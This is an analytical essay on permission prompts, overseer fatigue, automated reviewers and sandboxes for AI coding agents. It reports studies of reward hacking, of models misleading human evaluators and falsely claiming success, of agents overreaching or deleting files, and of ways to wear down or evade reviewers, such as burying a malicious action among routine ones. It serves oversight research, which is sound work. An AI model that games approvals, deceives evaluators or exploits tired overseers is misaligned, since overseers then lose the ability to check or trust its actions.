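The main argument for time limits is that proven false confessions have come from interrogations much longer than ordinary ones. Kassin and colleagues suggest that detectives should need a supervisor's permission to question a suspect past a set time, and again at regular intervals after that. Rules in England and Wales already guarantee suspects eight hours of continuous rest in any 24. The experiments on expected length also support telling suspects about the limit, because a suspect who knows when the questioning will end has less reason to confess early.

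In the United Kingdom, a suspect who is under 18 or has a mental health condition must have an independent adult present during police questioning. Kassin and colleagues want defence lawyers to attend as well. They cite an experiment in which people under physical stress had smaller rises in blood pressure when a supportive person was with them, but this doesn't show that a companion prevents false confessions. The companion also has to understand the situation, and some efforts to involve parents have left young suspects worse off because parents often don't know how to protect them.

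### What carries over to overseers

An overseer is under far less pressure than a suspect. Overseers sleep at home, can talk to colleagues and can usually close the agent's window, and the agent rarely accuses them of anything. We therefore can't use the 16-hour interrogations to estimate how often overseers give in.

However, an overseer also has less reason to hold out. Some suspects confess to murder even though they will suffer almost the whole punishment themselves. The small relief an overseer gets from saying yes may only have to outweigh a loss that is weeks away, may never happen and would mostly affect somebody else.

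Some people can also leave more easily than others. A hobbyist can abandon the task, but a developer with a release due tonight would miss the deadline by leaving. An employee whose whole shift consists of answering agents' requests has even less chance to escape them, because another prompt follows each one they close.

The analogy is also weaker when the harm is immediate. Discounting can help explain why someone approves a change that weakens a server's security, because an attacker might not exploit the weakness for months. It explains much less about why an overseer would approve a command that immediately deletes their own files.

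#### Relying on a later check

Innocent suspects sometimes confess because they trust that the truth will come out. Jeffrey Deskovic, who spent 16 years in prison for a rape and murder he didn't commit, said of his confession, "I thought it was all going to be O.K. in the end." Perillo and Kassin (2011) found the same tendency in experiments where they accused innocent participants of crashing a computer. Participants were more likely to confess if they were told that the machine had recorded their keystrokes, apparently because they expected the recording to clear them later.

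An overseer could also think that approving a request risks very little because backups, automated tests or a colleague reviewing the code tomorrow will catch or undo any mistake. This is sensible when the later check works and the action is reversible. But a backup can't recall data that an agent has already sent to a stranger, and the colleague may assume that the overseer has already checked the action.

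#### Which reforms might help

Limiting how often an agent may ask for approval is like limiting how long police may question a suspect. The overseer should know the limit in advance, or they may give in early to avoid an argument that the limit would have prevented. Recording the exchanges is less likely to restrain an agent than a detective, because cameras restrain detectives partly by making them care how they will look. But a log that includes the refusals and the agent's arguments could show the company that built the agent where its product wears people down.

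Open questions might also help, because an overseer can't answer "What should I do about the old files?" with just "yes". But writing an answer takes longer than clicking, and a tired overseer could reply "whatever you think is best", which gives the agent more authority than approving one command would have.

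## What an approval does after it is given

A permission prompt disappears once the overseer answers it, but other people and systems may keep using the answer. A colleague may assume that someone has checked the command, and the agent's software may stop asking about similar ones. A company may use the answer to train a model, and a manager may look it up after an accident. All of them rely on the overseer having judged the action, even if the overseer only wanted the prompt to go away.

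### What an approval shows about the action

Suppose 1% of an agent's requests are harmful and an overseer approves 98% of the harmless ones. Suppose they also approve 86.4% of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's testers did. Out of 10,000 requests, the overseer then approves about 86 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,702 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The share of approved requests that are harmful is

(0.01 × 0.864) ÷ (0.01 × 0.864 + 0.99 × 0.98) = 0.88%.

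The chance of harm was 1% before the overseer approved and 0.88% afterwards, so a colleague who relies on the approval is hardly safer than if nobody had reviewed the request.

An approval multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by (1 − *c*) ÷ *g*, where *c* is the catch rate and *g* is the share of harmless requests that the overseer allows. With a catch rate of 13.6% and 98% of harmless requests allowed, the factor is 0.88. For testers who had answered 50 prompts and caught only about 5% of dangerous commands, it would be 0.97. The 98% is an assumption, because Anthropic didn't report how its testers answered harmless prompts. If they allowed only 86.4% of harmless requests, the same share as for dangerous ones, their approvals wouldn't change the odds.

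Refusals are more informative. This overseer refuses about 14 harmful requests and 198 harmless ones, so 6.4% of refused requests are harmful, more than six times the share among all requests.

Additional approvals reduce the chance of harm only slowly. If ten such overseers independently approved the same request, the chance would fall to 0.29%. Anthropic's automated reviewer caught 89% of harmful requests in the same test. If it also allowed 98% of harmless ones, its approval alone would lower the chance to 0.11%. Ten colleagues are also unlikely to judge independently, since people may read less carefully when they see that others have approved.

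### How one yes becomes a standing rule

Many agents offer to remember an approval. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, OpenAI's Codex asks to replace the word "hello" in one file outside the project folder. The user can approve and stop Codex from asking again about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. An overseer who picks that option to avoid the next prompt permits later edits after seeing only a one-word change.

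Such permissions are common. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule by June 2026 that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had bypassed the prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

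Many of the rules are broader than they look. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which can run whatever program the agent writes. It isn't clear whether "users" here means all active users or only those who have written a rule. If it means all active users, almost everyone with a rule has effectively allowed everything. If it means only those with a rule, about half of them have, or 24% of active users.

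Rules that allow or forbid a specific command often leave an agent able to do more than the overseer intended. For example, an agent forbidden to run the delete command `rm` can still delete the same file through Python.

#### What a standing rule changes

A standing rule makes little difference if the overseer wouldn't have read the prompts anyway. Someone who approves 86 of every 100 harmful commands will let through all 100 once a rule covers them, about 16% more. But someone who catches two thirds of the threats, like the average player in Wauters's browser game, would let through about 33 without the rule and 100 with it. So a rule created by a tired developer may do little damage that evening and much more the next morning, when the developer would otherwise have read the prompts.

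Writing rules in advance isn't a sure remedy either, because in Yan's experiment such rules blocked less overreach than asking each time.

A permission can also outlast the job it was for. In one of the 290 reports behind *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

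The study concludes that excessive and uninformative prompts drive users to always allow requests. The reports make this plausible, since some involve people who turned on automatic approval to escape hundreds of prompts. They can't show how often this happens, because people who allow everything and have no trouble rarely file reports. Convenience could also explain much of the growth in Claude Code users' rules, even among people who find the prompts clear.

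Claude Code's automatic mode, in which a model reviews each action, suspends rules broad enough to let any program run. These rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A developer who switches to manual approval for this reason could reactivate an old rule allowing Python, and Python commands would then run without the prompts the developer meant to read.

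### Systems that learn from past answers

Software can also predict a user's answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked about 200 Americans to imagine training a personal assistant. For each piece of data a tool might request, participants chose whether to share it always, share it this time, withhold it this time or never share it. To predict these choices, the researchers combined a language model that used a person's earlier answers with a method that looked for people who had answered similarly.

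The predictor matched people's answers 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time on the quarter of requests where it was most confident. These figures are less impressive given that approving every request would have been right 69% of the time. Without any of the user's earlier answers, the predictor was right only 66.9% of the time. Even with all the available history, it granted 15.2% of the requests that users had refused.

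The predictor's accuracy also measures how often it agrees with the user, not whether sharing the data was sensible. When participants wrongly believed a task needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time, and a perfectly accurate predictor would reproduce those mistakes.

Wu and colleagues trained their predictor on unusually good answers. They first asked participants about privacy, warned them that tools might collect unnecessary data, and used only "always" and "never" answers for training. Clicks on everyday permission prompts would be much worse training data, since many may reflect the habit and fatigue that Salerno and colleagues warn about.

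Suppose the overseer who approves 86.4% of harmful requests makes their few refusals because they happen to be alert, not because of anything in the request. The best prediction for every request is then yes. A system that always predicted yes would be right 97.9% of the time, but it would catch no harmful requests, which is worse than the overseer, who catches 13.6% of them.

Learning from similar users could also spread one person's habits to another. The combined predictor tended to follow recommendations based on other people's answers even when the recommendations were wrong. If those people had been clicking through prompts, a careful user's assistant could become too permissive.

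Some systems learn from users' feedback as well as their decisions. Salerno and colleagues describe Hedwig, which uses both to adjust when a coding agent asks developers for input. Feedback may help distinguish decisions that reflect a preference from those made out of fatigue, because someone who explains an answer has probably thought about it.

### Training an agent on approvals

In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's outputs and adjust the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Mitchell and colleagues warn against counting an overseer's approval towards that score. A tired overseer may approve a plan because its explanation reads smoothly, when an alert one might have studied it and withheld approval. If training treats every approval as a success, the agent may learn to write confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. Overseers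 would then examine even less, and their approvals would become an even worse guide for the next round of training. This could happen without any developer intending it.

A simple model shows why. Let *s* be the chance that an overseer examines a request and *a* the chance that they approve it after examining it. If they approve everything they don't examine, the approval rate is

(1 − *s*) + *s* × *a*.

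With *s* at 30% and *a* at 90%, the approval rate is 97%. An agent that proposes better actions might raise *a* to 95%, which brings the approval rate to 98.5%. An agent whose prompts are so easy to skim that *s* falls to 15% also reaches 98.5%. Training that rewards only approval would reward both agents equally.

Approvals given out of fatigue can do damage even if the agent never learns to influence anyone. If each approval earns one point, an overseer like Anthropic's testers gives harmless actions an average of 0.98 points and harmful ones 0.864, so training favours harmless actions by 0.116. After 50 prompts, the gap shrinks to about 0.03. A harmful shortcut that earned slightly more for finishing the task could then score higher overall than a harmless action.

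Mitchell and colleagues argue this in a position paper and report no experiment of their own. The loop they describe depends on two conditions: developers must reward approvals, or something close to them, and the agent must learn to reduce scrutiny more easily than it learns to improve its actions.

#### What companies found when they trained on users' reactions

At least one company, Cursor, trains its coding agent on users' responses. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor turns these responses into rewards for its Composer model and can release an updated version every five hours. They don't mention approvals of permission prompts among the rewards, but they describe how the model exploited other rewards.

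At one point, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until the team changed the reward. The agent was interrupting people more, which is almost the reverse of what Mitchell and colleagues predict.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to hide, because they are trying to get work done and each attempt becomes a kind of bug report. The argument is persuasive for failures that annoy people, but less so for an approval someone gives to end a conversation, because that person may never notice anything to complain about.

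*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training Meta's chatbot to earn more of the heart reactions that users can attach to a message. Users gave hearts to only about one message in 1,000, often to close a conversation on a warm note. In a live test, the version with the strongest reward for hearts received 28% more of them, but it scored worse on helpfulness and safety in the researchers' own evaluation. When training pushed too hard for hearts, the model repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

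A heart usually expresses affection, not relief that a conversation is over, so this isn't a case of people approving something just to end the conversation. But the model still learned to imitate the moment when people tend to give positive feedback, which had little to do with how useful its answer was.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports a related problem with thumbs-up ratings. Users often gave them at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and skipped them when the model asked a clarifying question. A model trained to predict these ratings therefore scored long answers higher than questions. The developers judged these ratings unsuitable as a direct reward and used them only to help rank possible responses.

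Composer's reward encouraged too many questions, while the thumbs-up ratings encouraged too few. Training on approvals could therefore make an agent demand more or less of its overseer, depending on what the company counts.

#### Experiments in which models won undeserved approval

The basic problem predates language-model agents. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which people compared short videos of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to look as if it was grasping the object, and the researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth. Such cues wouldn't be enough for someone who no longer looks at what they are approving.

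In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long passages or write programs, using rewards based on human preferences or designed to resemble human checking. Paid evaluators then had only three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes for each program, and earned more when they were right.

Across three experiments, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after training, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. In one of the reading experiments, evaluators approved 65.1% of wrong answers after training, up from 41.0%. In the programming experiment, the share of wrong programs they approved rose by 18.3 points. The trained models sometimes invented evidence for their answers. They also wrote programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests but were harder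 to read.

This is the best evidence for part of the loop, because real people became worse at judging the outputs after the model was trained. The programs may also have become harder to check because they were less readable. However, the evaluators were under time pressure rather than worn out by repeated requests. The experiment also included only one round of training, so it doesn't show that poorer judgements would make the next model worse.

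In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran several rounds of training with language models playing the users. In one scenario, a booking failed and the simulated user couldn't see the error. Admitting the failure tended to bring negative feedback, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.

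In a different scenario, some simulated users rewarded a therapy chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users did so, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and treated everyone else normally. Training did not change its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

An agent might similarly learn to recognise tired overseers, for example by their short replies late in the day, and give them less careful explanations. Nobody appears to have tested this with real people, and a simulated user may be far easier to exploit than a real one. Still, the result suggests that an average over all overseers could miss such a problem.

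The experiments leave little doubt that training on human feedback can teach a model to earn approval without doing better work. Fatigue may add to this effect, but that is still conjecture. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users show signs of tiredness. They also argue that developers should compare approvals with an independent measure of how well people are overseeing the agent before training on those approvals.

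### Blame for the person who approved

After an accident, an approval is a record that a person let the action go ahead. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. In her analogy, that person protects the system's reputation the way a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

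An agent's overseer can easily end up in this position. Mitchell and colleagues write that oversight falls almost entirely on users, and that companies and policymakers urge them to check AI systems without giving them the means to do it well. The developer who approved `python3 setup.py` could not tell from the prompt what the script would do, yet the log would show that they allowed it.

Accidents with agents usually have several causes. Among the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the software that runs the agent's commands contributed to 218, the model's mistakes to 168, and the user's review to 105. Some reports count toward more than one cause, and the figures reflect the researchers' judgement of mostly self-selected reports. Still, an investigation that stopped at the user's approval would miss more common causes.

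Blame can give overseers a reason to read the prompts, because it adds to what they would lose from a harmful action. In the earlier worked example, a loss of about 11 hours was enough to give them that reason.

But the example assumed that reading the prompt reveals the harm half the time. If the prompt is so uninformative that reading it reveals the harm only 2% of the time, reading would be worth the overseer's time only if they stood to lose at least about 278 hours. Harsher blame would then mostly push people to refuse anything unfamiliar or avoid the role. The company that designed the prompt could do much more by making the harm visible, but it has less reason to do so if the overseer takes the blame.

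If about 86% of people approve a dangerous command in the same conditions, then approving it is weak evidence that this overseer was unusually careless. They may still have been careless, particularly if the command's wording made clear that it would erase a disk, but replacing them would probably not prevent the next accident.

A fairer record would include what the overseer saw, how long the prompt was on screen, and whether the overseer, a standing rule or a predictor answered it. Of the practitioners who answered the permission questions from Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% wanted persistent information or audit logs. But detailed records could also make overseers easier to blame. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring how people oversee agents is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to evaluate overseers' performance.

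## Asking less often, and who decides instead

If overseers stop reading permission prompts because they see too many, an agent that asks less often could be safer than one that asks about everything. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to show how this might happen.

In the simulation, a program scores 125 actions of a coding agent for risk. It lets the low-scoring ones run and sends the rest to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's reliability *r* is the chance of catching a dangerous action, and it depends on the load, or how many requests have reached the reviewer so far:

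*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − *C*)).

The reviewer catches everything up to a capacity of *C* requests. Each request beyond that lowers reliability, *r*, by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25 and a load of 45, the reviewer is 20 requests over capacity, so *r* is 1 − 0.02 × 20, or 0.6. The reviewer would then miss a dangerous action 40% of the time.

If the program sends the reviewer too few actions, it lets dangerous ones run without review, but if it sends too many, the reviewer gets tired and approves dangerous ones. With a reviewer capacity of 25, 42% of the dangerous actions got through when the program sent 80 of the 125 actions (64%), compared with 57% when it sent them all. The reviewer's reliability is lowest once the load reaches 65. About half of the requests arrive after that point when the program sends all 125, but only about a fifth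 do when it sends 80.

Turan assumed the fatigue and did not measure it. As Turan acknowledges, the result that asking less can be safer follows from the formula. A reviewer who never tired would do best by seeing everything. Turan was also the only person who labelled the actions, and picked hard ones, two thirds of which counted as dangerous, so we can't infer much about real projects from the percentages.

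The formula also shows how an attacker could exploit prompts. Suppose an attacker hides one malicious action behind 50 routine ones. If a program sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the reviewer's load reaches about 45 requests and the attack succeeds 40% of the time. If the program sends only 26%, the reviewer is still fresh and catches the attack. The attacker would then need about 100 routine actions before the reviewer starts making mistakes.

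The benefit of fewer prompts depends on how well the overseer reviews when fresh. Turan's fresh reviewer is perfect, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 prompts. Suppose the number of prompts caused the whole decline, and a filter keeps the overseer fresh while passing on a share *s* of the harmful requests. The catch rate is then *s* × 17%, which beats 5% as long as the filter passes on at least 30% of harmful requests. Even a crude filter would therefore help, but one that passed on every harmful request would still leave about 83% of harmful actions to run. Doing much better requires a safeguard other than human approval.

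### Rules that people set in advance

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan tested two ways of asking people for approval less often. The experiment had 113 participants in three groups. The first group, of 34 people, approved or refused each of a simulated assistant's 18 actions, seven of which overreached. The second group began by setting a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For the third group, a model let eight actions run and passed the other ten to the participant.

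| | Asked about every action | Set rules in advance | Model passed on some actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 39.6% | 53.9% |
| Overreach approved when shown | 40.3% | 66.8% | 46.1% |

The rules cut prompts by about 40% but blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than asking every time. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Only 15 of the 148 overreach actions that ran were permitted by an "allow" rule. Even for private information, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". Every such action was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing they needed, but they couldn't have known that when they set the rule.

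It isn't clear why this group approved so much. People who chose "never" saw no prompts of that kind, so the prompts went to the more permissive participants. That can't be the full explanation, because 60% of all overreaching actions ran in this group, even when the total includes those blocked by rules, compared with 40% in the group that saw everything. Participants may have felt they had already taken a precaution by choosing "ask", but Yan didn't ask them for their reasons. More than half of this group joined later and weren't randomly assigned, though the gap was slightly larger among those who were.

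The third group is the better test of asking less. The model sent people all seven overreach actions, so their share of the prompts rose from 39% to 70%. If people read more closely when prompts are fewer and more often deserve a refusal, this group should have refused more. It refused slightly less, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Participants therefore didn't read more closely when they saw fewer prompts, but the experiment couldn't show any relief from long-run fatigue, because its 18 prompts are fewer than the 25 that Turan's reviewer handles without error. The experiment is evidence against the assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything, though some participants probably approved overreach because they liked the idea.

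Participants didn't notice the weaker protection, and all three groups reported a high sense of control. The rules didn't clearly save time either. People who set rules spent an average of 129 seconds setting them and answering prompts, compared with 142 seconds for those who answered every prompt.

### Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

A company can decide which actions need approval instead of leaving the rules to users. A common approach is to ask only when a mistake would be hard to reverse. This raises the expected loss *L* for the remaining prompts, which makes each one more worth reading.

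Claude Code's automatic mode works partly this way. As Anthropic explains, tools that only read or search run without review. So do edits to files inside the project, because version control lets people inspect the changes afterwards. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to review.

Whether an action is reversible can depend on the state of the project. The command `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted changes (those not yet saved as a version). This is harmless if everything is committed, but can otherwise erase a day's work, so Anthropic now gives its automated reviewer the project's current status before such commands. Reading a file doesn't change it, but if the agent reads a password and sends it elsewhere, the leak can't be undone.

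There is also no agreed list of risky actions. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The "cautious" reviewer called 45 of them safe, and the "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 safe. A model playing roles is a poor substitute for real people, but a company that sets one threshold for everybody will probably run into similar disagreements.

#### Hospitals that removed minor alerts

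Hospitals, where doctors override most drug alerts, have tested this kind of sorting on real decisions. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* describes a trial with 9,887 patients in Dutch intensive care units. The software showed only the drug interactions that pose a high risk in intensive care. Doctors gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations, after adjustment for differences between patients. Patients also had shorter stays in intensive care, and staff properly monitored more of the remaining combinations.

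The nine units switched to the new alerts in random order, so the trial is much better evidence than a before-and-after comparison. But only five had used interaction alerts before. In the other four, the trial apparently introduced alerts instead of removing them, so we can't attribute the whole benefit to asking less often.

The difference looks larger at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that a machine-learning system there produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than the old one and over eight times as many changes to prescriptions. The second figure could mean all changes or changes per alert. If it means changes per alert, total changes fell to about a twelfth, and the quieter system may have dropped useful warnings along with useless ones. Such a system can also add alerts. When two Boston hospitals tried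 it, 68.2% of its alerts were ones their existing software would never have shown.

*Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* reports an older comparison of two hospitals by Paterno and colleagues. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital whose software sorted alerts by severity, compared with 34% at the other. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, and clinicians at the first might not have been able to override those alerts.

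Hospital staff interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* admitted that they had too many alerts and hesitated to add more, but they rarely changed or retired old ones. Their organisation counted an alert as a success if it worked as designed, whether or not it improved anyone's decision. Companies that judge permission prompts the same way will keep useless ones too.

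### Sandboxes

Another way to ask less is to let an agent act freely inside a sandbox. By default, OpenAI's Codex can read files, edit files within a chosen folder and run local commands, but it has no network access. It has to ask before doing anything else.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. An automated reviewer judged the other 720, approving 713 and denying seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have answered 720 prompts instead of three.

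The sandbox is the more reliable of the two safeguards because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising danger. It limits the damage just as well when the overseer is exhausted or an attacker's hidden instructions have taken over the agent.

However, a sandbox protects only what lies outside it. Anthropic's *sandbox environments* page warns that an agent with network access can still leak any data it can read, and that an agent with write access to a project can still damage it. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's file tools and connections to other services run outside it unless the user puts the whole program in a container or virtual machine.

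A tight sandbox also takes effort to maintain because each new capability has to be configured. When the limits get in the way of ordinary work, people remove them, so an overly strict sandbox can protect less than a looser one that people leave on. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI let Codex run every command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One configuration file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself in "yolo" mode.

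### How an automated reviewer decides

An automated reviewer handles the requests that a sandbox or sorting rule doesn't settle. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* page, the reviewer in Codex replaces the person only for requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and the sandbox keeps its limits.

Anthropic's reviewer is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, because the agent might argue that a dangerous action is safe or that the user has already agreed to it. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where attackers hide instructions. The reviewer caught less overreach when Anthropic put both back in. It caught the most when it received only the proposed actions, but then it blocked things users had plainly requested.

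This design removes some of the pressures on a human overseer. The reviewer never receives the agent's arguments, so the agent can't use them to wear it down. In Anthropic's planted test, the reviewer's catch rate also stayed flat regardless of session length.

The reviewer works in two stages. First the model gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. This stage alone would block 8.5% of ordinary actions, based on 10,000 actions by Anthropic employees. Blocked actions go to a second stage, where the model reasons before it decides.

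| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed (52 cases) | Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage therefore allows some harmful actions that the first had rightly stopped, but it also leads to far fewer false blocks. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate for this kind of overreach could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

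If harmful actions are rare, most blocks are mistakes even at a false-block rate of 0.4%. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful. Among 10,000 actions, the reviewer would block about eight of the ten harmful ones and 40 harmless ones, so only one block in six would be right. A person who received these alerts would soon learn to ignore them. Here the agent receives them instead, with the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the decision, so a false block usually means one more attempt.

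After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Anthropic's Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if no user is present. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, 20 false blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions, so a short session that reaches that limit has probably run into a real problem.

The cap protects against an agent that keeps pushing, but the overseer then has to decide at a bad moment. The work has stalled after several failed attempts, and approving the request would let it continue. Someone who has seen no prompts all day may read this one carefully or approve it out of impatience. None of the published tests measured what people do at this point.

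### Serious harm in real sessions

The best evidence from real projects is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions. A model found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Manual approval also had a higher rate of harm at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Besides differences between users and tasks, flagging could produce this gap. Suppose ten of every 1,000 sessions cause serious harm in either mode, and the safety systems flag all ten. If they also flag 149 sessions without serious harm under manual approval, then 10 of 159 flagged sessions involve serious harm, or 6.3%. If they flag 407 such sessions under automated review, the rate is 10 of 417, or 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally harmful. Sessions that run for hours unattended might well trigger more of these extra flags. But they also give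 an agent more chances to do harm, which would make automated review look worse than it is.

The grading could also bias the results. If the model that graded the sessions resembles the one that reviewed the actions, it will tend to miss the same harms. Those harms would go uncounted mostly in automated sessions, because that is where the reviewer let them through. Anthropic could address both problems by having people grade a random sample of sessions in each mode, flagged or not.

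### Tests by vendors and outsiders

The companies that sell automated reviewers ran or paid for much of the research that supports using them. Anthropic did bring in outside testers from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, who inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic's reviewer missed 12% of these attacks before the company strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Apollo kept some of the attacks secret, so Anthropic couldn't tune the reviewer to them.

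Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test hidden instructions in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. With the reviewer switched on, none of the attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested. But without it, attacks on the company's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance to these attacks.

OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of overreach in synthetic cases and 99.3% of several kinds of attacks that use hidden instructions. Trębacz and colleagues still warn against treating it as a guarantee, because testers found ways to mislead it. They add that it isn't designed to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look benign, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

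An independent test produced far worse results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up files. The tools' permission reviewers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of unauthorised actions, respectively, and blocked between 10% and 37% of authorised ones. The researchers found no statistically significant evidence that the reviewers distinguished authorised actions from unauthorised ones.

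These tasks are ambiguous on purpose. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments without saying whose files it may delete. The benchmark permits only the user's own, so deleting a colleague's counts as overreach. In 132 of the 143 cases of overreach, the agent broke a rule that wasn't in the request or in anything it had read. Anthropic's 52 cases were more clear-cut, because an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The miss rate of Claude Code's reviewer therefore depends on how much the user has left unsaid, and neither 17% nor 54% is the general rate.

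Better models don't solve this problem, because a more capable model can understand a command better but still can't read a rule that nobody wrote down. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising both risk and what the user wanted, but when Yang and colleagues gave Codex's reviewer a stronger model, it missed 82 of 84 cases, up from 77. A stronger model cut the misses of Claude Code's reviewer from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because it refused to answer at the second stage and the product treats a refusal as a block. In another set of tasks, it also blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions, up from 23.

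#### Stating the limits

Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request saying what the agent could touch. Reviewers then missed 8–26% of the 132 cases where the rule had been missing, down from 67–92%. False blocks also fell, from 42% to 2% for Claude Code. The agents behaved better too, attempting no overreach in 384 new runs with the limits stated.

Some of the remaining misses happen because the reviewer isn't shown relevant information. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier result that Claude Code's reviewer never receives. The researchers ran a common procedure with nine models. Stating the limits reduced misses to 9%, and adding earlier results reduced them to 2%. Anthropic leaves those results out to protect the reviewer from hidden instructions, but without them it cannot detect some overreach.

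Other misses happened because the reviewer treated low risk as a substitute for permission. When the limits were stated, Codex's reviewer rated 76 of 84 overreach actions as poorly authorised. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it considered medium-risk, usually because the action was small or reversible. Sorting actions by reversibility has the same weakness, because a colleague may be able to restore files that an agent had no right to delete.

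### Blind spots that models share

If the agent and its reviewer learned from similar data, they may make the same mistakes. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong. Seven lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. Three stricter ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. The models judged both versions correctly in only 4% to 19% of matched pairs of correct and wrong code.

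AI reviewers can also praise an error. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of the instruction files that developers write for agents. Two of the AI tools found less than 4% of what human reviewers had flagged. In one case the file mentioned a folder that didn't exist, and the AI review listed the folder structure as a strength.

One response is to use a model from a different company as the reviewer. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) describes software that does this and checks that the reviewing model received the material and finished its review. That check matters because the developers found that their own system could count a cancelled review as complete. Their pilot covered only 20 pairs of tasks, however, and *Built on Broken Assumptions* gives reason to doubt the approach, since its reviewers failed on code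 from ten different models.

Both of those studies cover faulty work, which is often harder to recognise than a command that erases a disk. But even with dangerous commands, people don't seem to catch the ones that models miss. Anthropic's testers refused only 6 of the 116 planted commands that its automated reviewer allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point.

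### Who authorises the action

A model can check an action in a person's place, but it has no authority of its own over a user's files or a company's customers. It can only estimate what the person in charge would permit, and that person may never learn that the model decided for them.

This matters more now that automated review is the default. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in automatic mode on every plan where it is available. Someone who never opens the settings hands over these decisions without thinking about it.

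The usual reply is that people who click through prompts weren't exercising much authority either. This fairly describes most of Anthropic's testers, but not people who review every action carefully. Anthropic grants that automatic mode is arguably a step backwards for them.

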